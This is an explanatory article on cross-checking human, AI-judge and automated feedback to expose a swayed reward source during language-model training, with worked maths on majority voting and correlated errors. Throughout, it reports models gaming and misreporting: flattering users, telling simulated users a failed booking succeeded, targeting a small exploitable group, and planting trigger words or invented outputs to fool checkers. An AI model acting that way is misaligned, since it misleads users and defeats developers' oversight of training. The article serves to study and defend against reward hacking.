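# Cross-checking human, AI and automated feedback to expose an influenced source

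## Feedback sources, influence and the idea of a cross-check

Cross-checking feedback means scoring the same output of an AI system with two or more sources, and using the differences between the scores to find a source that no longer measures what it should. The technique mainly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train these models on feedback from people, other models and automatic tests, and training can push a model towards outputs that raise a score without being any better. For example, users who enjoy compliments give higher ratings to answers that contain them, and a test suite passes faulty programs if it doesn't check for their faults. A conflicting score from a second source alerts developers to a possible problem, but they get no warning if every source makes the same mistake.

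### The training loop

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then use scores to adjust its behaviour through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, explains that developers give the model a prompt, collect its responses, rate them according to a set of reward signals, and update the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". A feedback source is anything that scores the policy's outputs.

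In one common update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to one prompt, a source gives each response *i* a reward *r_i*, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for each:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, the others less.

Suppose a user writes in an essay that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and asks whether this is right. The policy writes four responses. Three explain, with some hedging, that the claim is a myth. The fourth praises the user's careful research and confirms the claim without hesitation. Only the fourth gets a thumbs-up. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the flattering answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each correct answer about −0.58. The next version of the policy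 is slightly more likely to flatter and confirm, whatever the user's reason for the thumbs-up.

### Four kinds of source

*RubricHub* (2026) gives the rough order in which developers turned to different kinds of feedback. They started with human comparisons of responses, then used outcomes that a computer can check, and then written rubrics for tasks with no clear right answer.

Human raters can draw on anything they know when judging a response, but their time is limited. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Judging a program took up to ten minutes and cost as much as $9. At such prices, nobody rates every output of a training run by hand. Ratings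 from ordinary users cost the developer nothing, but users often see less than a paid rater would. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to help simulated users book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The users could not see the tool call, admitting the error tended to earn bad feedback, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

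A reward model is a stand-in for human raters. Developers train it on people's choices between responses until it can predict which response people would prefer, then run it on every output at low cost. It scores each output from the text alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes such models as broadly applicable but potentially opaque, because they give scores without reasons. If the raters whose choices were used in training liked confident confirmation, a high score for the Great Wall answer correctly predicts their preference.

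An AI judge is a language model with instructions to grade outputs, often against a rubric. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) call such judges "verifiers". They score a response by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the total of the positive weights. If a rubric gives a weight of 5 to saying that the Wall is invisible from the Moon and 2 to a friendly tone, the flattering answer scores 2/7, provided the judge catches the mistake. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.08 with the cheapest judge whose price the paper lists and $133.20 with the most expensive. A judge sees the whole response, including any persuasive passages, and this can lead to serious errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a case in which AI judges approved a response consisting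 of a single colon.

Verifiers, in the narrower sense used from here on, are automatic checks such as a comparison with an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. They take few resources to run, and tone doesn't affect their results. A comparison with the reference answer "not visible" fails the flattering response however charming it is. But someone has to supply the key or tests, and the check covers only what that person wrote down, so a response that says "not visible" for an absurd reason passes. Verifiers also make errors. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

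### The true objective, the human rating and the training reward

All of these sources are substitutes for what developers want. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The true objective, R*, is what the model should achieve, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes experts, often several, working without a time limit. The human rating, R-human, is one person's verdict under time pressure. That person may miss subtle errors and tends to approve wrong answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The training reward, R-train, is the automatic score that the policy optimises, and developers commonly build it to imitate the human rating.

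In a pilot study for their programming experiment, people checking a program wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. The researchers therefore set the training reward to 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts. So a developer who compared the training reward with human ratings would have found good agreement, but much of it would have been about something other than whether the programs were correct.

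*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose real goal is a user who would be happy after inspecting the result for hours. Because such inspections take so long, training has to rely on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether the user looks pleased or any dirt is visible. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, add that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes secure feedback, meaning that the reward the system receives always matches the true one. They drop this assumption and use a formalism in which the true reward defines success and is beyond the system's reach, while the feedback passes through a "corruption function". The function's result depends on the state of the world, which the system's own actions can change.

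Even with a better proxy, a developer cannot rule out failure by inspecting the proxy alone. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. The theorem does not show that any given proxy will fail, because the set includes many policies that a real training run would never reach.

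### Random error, fixed bias and influence

A source can be wrong in several ways, and they call for different responses. A user who meant to press thumbs-down and hit the wrong button has made a random error: the slip has nothing to do with what the response said. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a source rewards a bad output and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a good one. Good outputs then earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and bad ones ρ⁺, which leaves a gap of

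J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With both error rates at 20%, good outputs receive an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.2. The signal is weaker but still favors good outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduced J to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Tolerance differs between models, though, and another model collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped.

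A fixed bias is tied to a feature of the output or the task and exists before training starts. A checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" will do so every time, so rerunning it does not help. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies such errors in code training, where a deployed test suite wrongly passes programs on particular tasks. Some biases do little lasting damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums with a checker that was perfect except for one planted flaw at a time. When the checker rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and reached a similar final score, but later.

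A policy can influence a feedback source once it can produce whatever triggers a false approval. The source is swayed when its scores rise without any improvement in what it should measure. The model doesn't need to intend this, because training samples many outputs and reinforces the ones that score well, which amounts to a search for the source's weak points. Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw that approved any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", models put it at the front of mostly sound arithmetic. Soon nearly every output was rewarded, so rewards no longer differed within each group of outputs and progress stalled. When the word was "python", the policy began writing code and inventing a number as the code's output. Gupta and Joshi quote final accuracies from the study of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

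The initial error rate poorly predicted the outcome, and a flaw that rarely fired at first could still lead to collapse. The outcome depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger by chance and how much extra reward the trigger earned. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Random noise keeps the same error rate throughout a run, but when the planted flaw was to accept near misses, the share of wrong answers that the checker passed rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. A reliability figure measured before training therefore describes the source before the policy has had any effect on it.

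Influence can also be selective. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of their simulated users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from context and behaved properly with the rest, so an average over all users would look healthy. The users were language models, so the result shows that training can produce this targeting when such people exist, but it is little evidence of how common they are. Kumar and colleagues raise the further possibility that a system changes the source itself. For example, a digital assistant could make its user dependent on addictive games and therefore easier to satisfy.

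### The three jobs of a cross-check

The Great Wall answer gets 1 from the user and 0 from the answer key. A cross-check uses that difference. The idea is old: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested that a combination of several rewards might be harder to hack than one, but warned that some bad behaviour would affect all of them together. This is the problem of correlated errors.

A cross-check must detect that something is wrong, identify the influenced source, and set the reward the policy gets in the meantime. Spacecraft engineers divide fault handling in much the same way. *On-Board Model-Based Fault Diagnosis for Autonomous Proximity Operations* (Schulte and Spencer, 2018) defines fault detection as determining that something unexpected has occurred, isolation as determining its possible source, and recovery as the action that keeps or regains control.

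Detection is easiest when the sources should match exactly. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a NASA guide, explains that synchronised flight computers with identical inputs agree bit for bit, so any deviation from the majority indicates a fault. Where the inputs differ slightly, designers must tolerate some deviation, and a threshold that is too tight causes false alarms. Feedback sources are far less alike than flight computers. A user may reject an answer for being rude even though it matches the answer key. Some disagreement is therefore normal, and a developer has to know how much before treating any excess as a sign that a source has been influenced.

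A mismatch between two sources isn't enough to identify which one is wrong. Butler describes pairs of processors that shut down together when their outputs differ, which is safe but discards a working processor along with the broken one. In the Great Wall case, we can't tell from the two scores alone which to believe. We trust the key because we have separate grounds for thinking it right.

OpenAI had a disagreement of this kind in April 2025 and resolved it the wrong way. An update to its GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. By OpenAI's account, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI followed the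 users' feedback and launched the update, then began to withdraw it within days. Its user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the same sort of feedback that had just been added to the training reward. The testers' impressions, which were not part of that reward, were the better evidence.

Training continues during diagnosis, so the policy needs an interim reward. Common practice is to merge all the scores into one number. Averaging gives a score of 0.5 to both the flattering answer and a blunt, correct answer that matches the key but displeases the user, so the policy has no incentive to prefer the correct one. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a merged score can keep rising while correctness falls. When they added a reward for brevity to a reward for correctness, a model that had solved a remainder problem in 205 tokens gave a wrong answer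 in 8. They also note that the auditing methods they review do not trace a behaviour to a single reward.

Other rules have their own drawbacks. Taking the lower of the two scores gives the flattering answer 0, but it also gives the blunt answer 0. Leaving disputed outputs out of the update avoids rewarding the error but discards the cases the policy could learn most from. Following the answer key works here but fails wherever the key is wrong. An expert with enough time could settle the dispute with a gold label, the most trusted judgement available, but developers can get gold labels for only a small sample of outputs.

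## When disagreement can identify a swayed source

In the Great Wall example, the answer key settles the dispute only because we have outside reasons to trust it. Without such reasons, a developer has only the scores and whatever they can safely assume about how many sources are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how much an AI system can learn from those two things. Its model describes an agent moving through a simple world, and only part of it applies to a language model with several graders.

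### True and observed reward

The world consists of states, such as the rooms of a house, and actions that move the agent between them. Each state *s* has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. As in the work of Kumar and colleagues, the agent sees only an observed reward R̂(s), which has passed through a corruption function C:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

Where the reward channel works, C_s leaves the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and C_s then turns every true reward into 1. The same notation covers a bug in a scoring program or an agent deceiving its supervisor.

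Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows exactly how its world works. Their No Free Lunch theorem applies when an agent cannot rule out any combination of true reward function and corruption function. Every such agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Take a world with true reward Ṙ and corruption C, and build another with

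Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The mirror world swaps good and bad, and its corruption function swaps them back before doing what C did. Both worlds therefore show the agent identical rewards, and the agent acts identically in both. Over *t* steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t*, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Let M and m be the highest and lowest true totals that any agent could get in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the agent's average regret across the pair is

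½[M + (t − m) − t] = ½(M − m)

In at least one of the two worlds, it does at least this badly. Since M − m is the largest regret possible in the original world, applying the argument to the world where M − m is greatest gives the theorem.

In the Great Wall ratings, the user's preference for the flattering answer also has two opposite explanations that fit equally well. In one, the answer is good and the user is reliable. In the other, the answer is bad and the user's ratings are reversed. We can't determine which is correct by collecting more ratings from the same user.

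Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. The theorem is useful in practice because it makes developers state their assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most *q* states are corrupt, and that designers may have made certain states safe. They reject the assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because all their examples violate it. The shower, for example, gives the maximum reward for something worthless.

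A limit on *q* does not protect an ordinary agent. Even if at most two states can be corrupt, an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward can have a long-run loss of 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1, when there are 100 risky states. This happens because the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation contradicts the reward it observes in the shower.

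### Learning about one state from another

The proposed remedy is "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while in another. For example, the robot could go to the kitchen and ask a person whether it should stand in the shower. A short circuit in the shower would not affect the answer it hears there.

The paper illustrates this with two states, s₁ and s₂, whose rewards are each 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt. In s₁, the agent receives a report that s₁ is worth 0 and s₂ is worth 1. It then moves to s₂ and receives the same report. If the report were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can conclude that it is true.

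An ordinary agent would receive feedback only about s₁ while in s₁ and only about s₂ while in s₂. It would get the same numbers, 0 and 1, but either could be false. The true pair might be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), and the agent could exclude only (1, 0).

Theorem 19 generalises the example. Suppose that the agent can travel between all states and that at most *q* of them are corrupt. It can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can observe the reward from either at least one safe state or more than 2*q* states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward, because at most *q* reports are false and the remaining reports, at least *q* + 1 of them, all match.

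Everitt and colleagues apply this condition to several ways of teaching an agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies it only if there is no corruption. Stories about human values satisfy it more easily, since an agent can hear about any situation from many sources. Careful human evaluations also satisfy it more easily when they are given in a laboratory where designers have secured the channel. The researchers suggest that agents drawing on several kinds of evidence are probably the safest.

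All of this depends on the limit. Without one, a world in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way looks exactly like a world with no corruption. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for panels of AI judges. Write judge *j*'s score as the truth plus *c*, an error that all the judges share, plus *u_j*, an error of its own. The panel's average is the truth plus *c* plus the average of the individual errors, ū. A judge's distance from the average is then

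u_j − ū

and *c* has dropped out. A panel whose members all overrate flattery by the same amount disagrees no more than a sound panel would. The paper concludes that scores and disagreement can't reveal such an error without an external anchor or further assumptions.

### The q + 1 and 2q conditions

The theorem applies to feedback if we treat the output being scored as the state whose reward the agent is learning, and the sources as the states from which it observes that reward. A gold label corresponds to a safe state, so one is enough. Without one, a developer has to assume that at most *q* sources are swayed.

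If *q* + 1 sources give the same verdict, that verdict is right, because at least one of them must be sound. In the two-state example, *q* was 1 and two reports matched. If they had not matched, the agent could not have identified the right verdict. A developer who wants to guarantee in advance that the agent can identify it needs more than 2*q* sources, so that at least *q* + 1 are sound and agree with one another.

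When *q* is 1, a developer can detect a conflict between two sources but can't tell which one was swayed, as with the Great Wall scores. A third source breaks the tie, provided that at most one of the three is swayed. If two may be swayed, the developer needs five sources, because four could split two against two, and either pair could be the swayed one.

Engineers who protect control systems from tampering have a general form of this rule. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, prove that a set of sensors without noise can correct *q* false readings exactly when it can detect 2*q*. If one set of readings fits two different truths, each with *q* false sensors, an attacker who altered those 2*q* sensors could change the correct readings for one truth into the correct readings for the other without being detected. When *n* sources all measure the same thing, detecting up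 to *q* false ones requires *n* > *q*, and identifying them requires *n* > 2*q*.

A developer can use what one output reveals about the sources when judging the next. If *q* is 2 and a three-to-two vote exposes two swayed sources out of five, the other three must be sound, and the developer can then rely on any one of them. This works only if the same sources stay swayed. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) argues that it is realistic to assume a fixed set of attacked sensors, because taking over a sensor is slow compared with how quickly the system makes its estimates.

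### Where the analogy is loose

A fixed set is harder to defend for feedback sources, because a source can be sound on most outputs and swayed on a few. The model trained by Williams and colleagues, for example, misbehaved only with the 2% of users who would reward it. A developer therefore has to apply the limit to each output separately and can't rely on a source's clean record. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent's own actions change the corruption function, as happens when a policy learns what a grader rates highly.

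The analogy is weakest on the source of the corruption. In the model, corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, so the shower can't affect the person in the kitchen. But a feedback source usually has to read the output it is judging, and that output is what sways it. If a confident tone impresses one reader, it may impress the others too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption suits faulty sensors and that mistaken evaluations probably need a different one. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a later method that gives the agent feedback on a different action from the one it takes. For a language model, the closest equivalent to the person in the kitchen may be a checker that sees only the final answer, without the compliments around it.

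Sound sources also disagree with each other. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) tested a system in which AI evaluators score answers and a robust average of the scores determines the winner. For one answer, the eight honest evaluators gave scores from 19 to 100. The researchers then added faulty evaluators one at a time. The system kept choosing an honest answer with up to six of them and failed with seven. If the eight honest evaluators had given identical scores, they would have outvoted the seven faulty ones, but scattered scores give less protection. If seven swayed sources all give the maximum, the median of the fifteen scores is the highest of the eight honest ones, however inaccurate it is.

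Developers can ignore small differences, as Butler's flight-computer designers do, but Lee and colleagues point out that a small false reading can't be told apart from noise. This is tolerable in their setting because undetected errors can shift the final estimate only by a limited amount. In training, however, small errors can have large effects. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. When a group's scores are otherwise equal, a bias of 0.02 can steer an update as strongly as a bias of 1, and a disagreement threshold loose enough to be usable would miss the smaller bias.

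### Whether anyone can know q

Research on attacked sensors generally takes as given a limit on how many sensors are attacked. *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020), for instance, assumes such a limit but makes no assumptions about how the attacker alters the readings. An engineer may be able to justify the limit by the effort needed to break into each device. But a policy needs no extra effort to reach more AI judges, because an output that sways one also goes to all the others.

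The best evidence on AI judges concerns ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate or learned influence, but it is still a fair test of whether a small *q* is a safe starting point. The results are discouraging. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. If *q* is 1, three judges are more than 2*q*, so the majority should always be right. It was right on 93.3% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark, and on 68.0% of 300 pairs from a safety dataset. On the remaining pairs, at least two of the three judges contradicted the reference label.

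Larger panels don't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no limit below nine on the number of wrong judges held for every item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these "errors" are contestable, because Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which human annotators disagreed most, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Still, a developer could hardly count on the cases in training being easier.

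Mixing different kinds of source does not guarantee a small *q*. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a separate class of automatic grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when their instructions included warnings about the likely causes.

A failure rate measured on one task also doesn't carry over to the next. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) counted how often AI judges produced a reply that software couldn't read, which the scoring system then recorded as a zero. The average rate was 0.59% on one dataset and 3.38% on another, and one small judge failed on 33% of a set of multilingual prompts. This variation is a problem for methods that need the rate as an input, such as the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of outlying scores and so keeps bad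 scores if the share is too small or loses good ones if it is too large. They prefer the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores, because it needs no such setting. It still requires most judges to be sound, because a corrupted majority can imitate any pattern of scores, making it impossible to recover the true score without further assumptions.

Developers can sometimes replace *q* with a different assumption. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true reward changes gradually between similar states while corruption causes sudden jumps. Its algorithm looks for states whose observed rewards differ from those of their neighbours by more than the distance between them allows, and removes the worst of these states until no violations remain. In a small grid world, true rewards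 on adjacent squares differed by at most 1, but corrupt squares showed a reward of 11 where the true reward was 6. An ordinary learner headed for the corrupt squares and earned an average true reward of 48. With the algorithm, it earned 64, the highest possible, after about 1.8 times as many episodes as a learner with uncorrupted rewards.

This idea has some appeal for language models, but someone has to define similarity separately for each kind of task. Two answers that differ only in a compliment should have nearly the same true reward, so a jump from thumbs-down to thumbs-up between them is suspicious. But changing one digit can make a correct sum wrong, in which case the true reward also changes sharply.

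Known error rates are another substitute. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) reviews work showing that, given an estimate of how a source corrupts rewards, one can construct a reward that is correct on average. For pass-or-fail scores with the error rates defined earlier, the corrected reward is

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

If both error rates are 20%, the correction changes a pass to 1.33 and a fail to −0.33, so good outputs average exactly 1 and bad outputs average exactly 0. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, which training can make outdated. Methods that infer reliability from patterns of agreement don't need labels, but they make their own assumptions about how errors are related.

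If cross-checking isn't possible, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the high-scoring states instead of always taking the highest. In a favourable environment, where high rewards are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average loss per step is at most about 0.06. This bound also depends on *q*.

### What a disagreement flag is worth

Many developers will have two cheap sources, no reliable value for *q* and only enough reviewers to check a fraction of the outputs. Flagging every disagreement is then like screening patients for a disease, because its usefulness depends on how rare the condition is.

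Suppose a policy produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 sway source A. Source B disagrees with A on 90% of these, or 180 outputs. The two sources also disagree for ordinary reasons on 15% of the other 9,800, or 1,470 outputs. Reviewers therefore receive 1,650 disagreements, of which only 180, or 10.9%, involve sway. This is still much better than checking 1,650 outputs at random, which would find about 33 swayed ones. But a developer who assumed that A was swayed whenever B disagreed would be wrong about eight times for every time they were right.

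The rate of ordinary disagreement makes a large difference, and in practice it varies widely. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, had two AI judges decide whether agents had cheated. Their agreement ranged from 86.4% on one type of task to 97.8% for one of the agents. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), two judges differed on whether to give a failing score at only 0.92% of 72,587 points. Putting these rates into the example, with everything else unchanged, gives:

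| Ordinary disagreement | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that involve sway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,470 | 1,650 | 10.9% |
| 13.6% | 1,333 | 1,513 | 11.9% |
| 2.2% | 216 | 396 | 45.5% |
| 0.92% | 90 | 270 | 66.7% |

The share in the first row depends just as much on how often outputs sway A. It falls to 1.2% if only 20 of the 10,000 do, and rises to 60% if 2,000 do. Flags are therefore least informative early on, when the problem is still small and easiest to fix.

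The total number of flags can be more useful than any single flag. With no sway, the example would produce about 1,500 flags, and chance would usually move that figure by a few dozen. An extra 150 would stand out, so the developer could tell that something had changed, but not which outputs were responsible. This works only if the ordinary rate of disagreement is stable. If the policy starts writing longer answers and that rate rises from 15% to 16.5%, the count also goes up by about 150.

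Reviewers who trace disagreements often find mundane explanations. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reports 24 cases in which one checker accepted an agent's solution and the main scoring system had recorded a failure. Ten came from out-of-date reference data. In others, the solution was correct, but an AI judge had objected to how the agent behaved, which the checker was never meant to assess. Before these causes were traced, the fact that all 24 disagreements ran in the same direction might have suggested that the agents had fooled the checker.

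A consistent difference in strictness doesn't show who is right either. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), four AI judges looked for reward hacking in the same 2,272 trials, and one labelled far more trials suspicious than the others did. The paper warns that these comparisons don't show that any judge is more accurate.

The 90% catch rate is the most optimistic number in the worked example, because it depends on B being largely unaffected by whatever sways A. If the same flattery also sways B, and B catches only 20% of the swayed outputs, then only 40 of the 1,510 flags (2.6%) are true cases. Both sources approve the other 160 swayed outputs, so those raise no flag.

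## Correlated errors and the number of independent sources

The more strongly the sources' errors are correlated, the more swayed outputs get past every source. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same outputs more often than independent errors would. If errors were independent, a developer could solve most of the problem by adding sources.

### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet described the ideal case in 1785. Suppose that *n* jurors, an odd number, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability *p*, and they err independently. The majority is then right with probability

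P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if *p* is above one half, P rises with the size of the jury and approaches 1. With *p* = 0.8, a single juror is right 80% of the time, a majority of three 89.6% and a majority of nine 98.0%. If *p* is below one half, larger juries do worse.

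The gain from adding jurors comes entirely from the independence of their errors. Given the right answer, one juror's error must not make another's more or less likely. If nine jurors all take their opinion from the same newspaper, their majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single juror.

Each of the nine AI judges Kohli tested was right on about two-thirds of the items. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, and its majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

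### The effective number of sources

We can express this loss as a number of sources. Let each of *n* sources have an error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

(1/n²) [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n) [1 + (n − 1)r]

The first term in the brackets on the left adds up the individual variances, and the second adds a covariance of rσ² for each ordered pair of sources. An average of *m* independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of sources:

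n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent sources. Three are already equivalent to 1.5, so the other six add only 0.3. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, so a developer who keeps adding sources with this correlation will never have the equivalent of more than two independent ones.

The formula also works for pass-or-fail verdicts if we count an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. Ignoring the formula can lead to false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

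### Shared and individual errors

In the previous section's notation, a judge's error is a shared part *c* plus an individual part *u*. The correlation tells us how large each part is. If *c* has variance rσ² and each *u* has variance (1 − r)σ², and all the parts are independent with an average of zero, then every source has variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*. The average squared difference between two sources is

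2(1 − r)σ²

while the variance of the panel's average error is

rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

Disagreement between the sources therefore reveals only the individual part. Extra sources reduce that part too, and leave the shared part as it was.

Suppose nine judges score answers out of 100, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5 between any two judges. Their scores for the same answer will typically scatter by about 7.1 points. A developer who believes the judges are independent will divide this by √9 and expect the panel's average to be off by about 2.4 points, when it is typically off by about 7.5.

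More accurate judges do not necessarily make fewer shared errors. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, assumes that as AI becomes more capable, individual errors disappear faster than shared ones. For example, if a judge's error rate falls from 20% to 10% while the shared portion of its errors rises from 30% to 60%, the rate of shared errors stays at 6%. The sources disagree less often, but a cross-check misses as many errors as before.

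### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Sources can make correlated errors even when they have never had contact. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for safety-critical programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers had proposed a method called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority of the results.

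Eckhardt and Lee imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input *x*. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the square of the mean failure rate, the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of the failure rate across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

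Suppose that half of all programs fail on each input in a hard tenth, and none fail on the rest. The mean failure rate is 5%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. The true figure is 2.5%, ten times as high, because the variance in failure rate across inputs adds 2.25 percentage points. On any one input, the two programs still fail independently. But if the first fails, the input must be from the hard tenth, so the chance that the second fails rises from 5% to 50%. The correlation is 0.0225/(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.47, so nine such programs count as only 1.9 independent ones.

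A low failure rate doesn't guarantee independence either. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000. If their failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but seventeen programs are needed to reach that rate.

When more than half of the programs fail on an input, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than one program chosen at random, and adding more programs makes this worse. Similarly, if most users like to be told they are right about the Great Wall when they are wrong, polling more of them makes a wrong verdict more likely.

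The result is an average over randomly chosen programs. Two particular programs may fail on separate inputs, so a developer who looks for sources with different weaknesses can do better than the formula suggests. Improving the sources may reduce this advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to programs that engineers continue to debug, and examines how testing can make each program more reliable but the set less diverse. A developer who corrects every AI judge using the same list of known mistakes runs a similar risk, because mistakes not on the list remain in all of them.

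### Independently written programs

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on real programs. Knight and Leveson supplied some in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

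Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out common faults. They ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a "gold" program, which had already undergone several million tests.

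Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, that would have happened on only about 126 cases if failures were independent. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the cause was not a common teacher or classroom.

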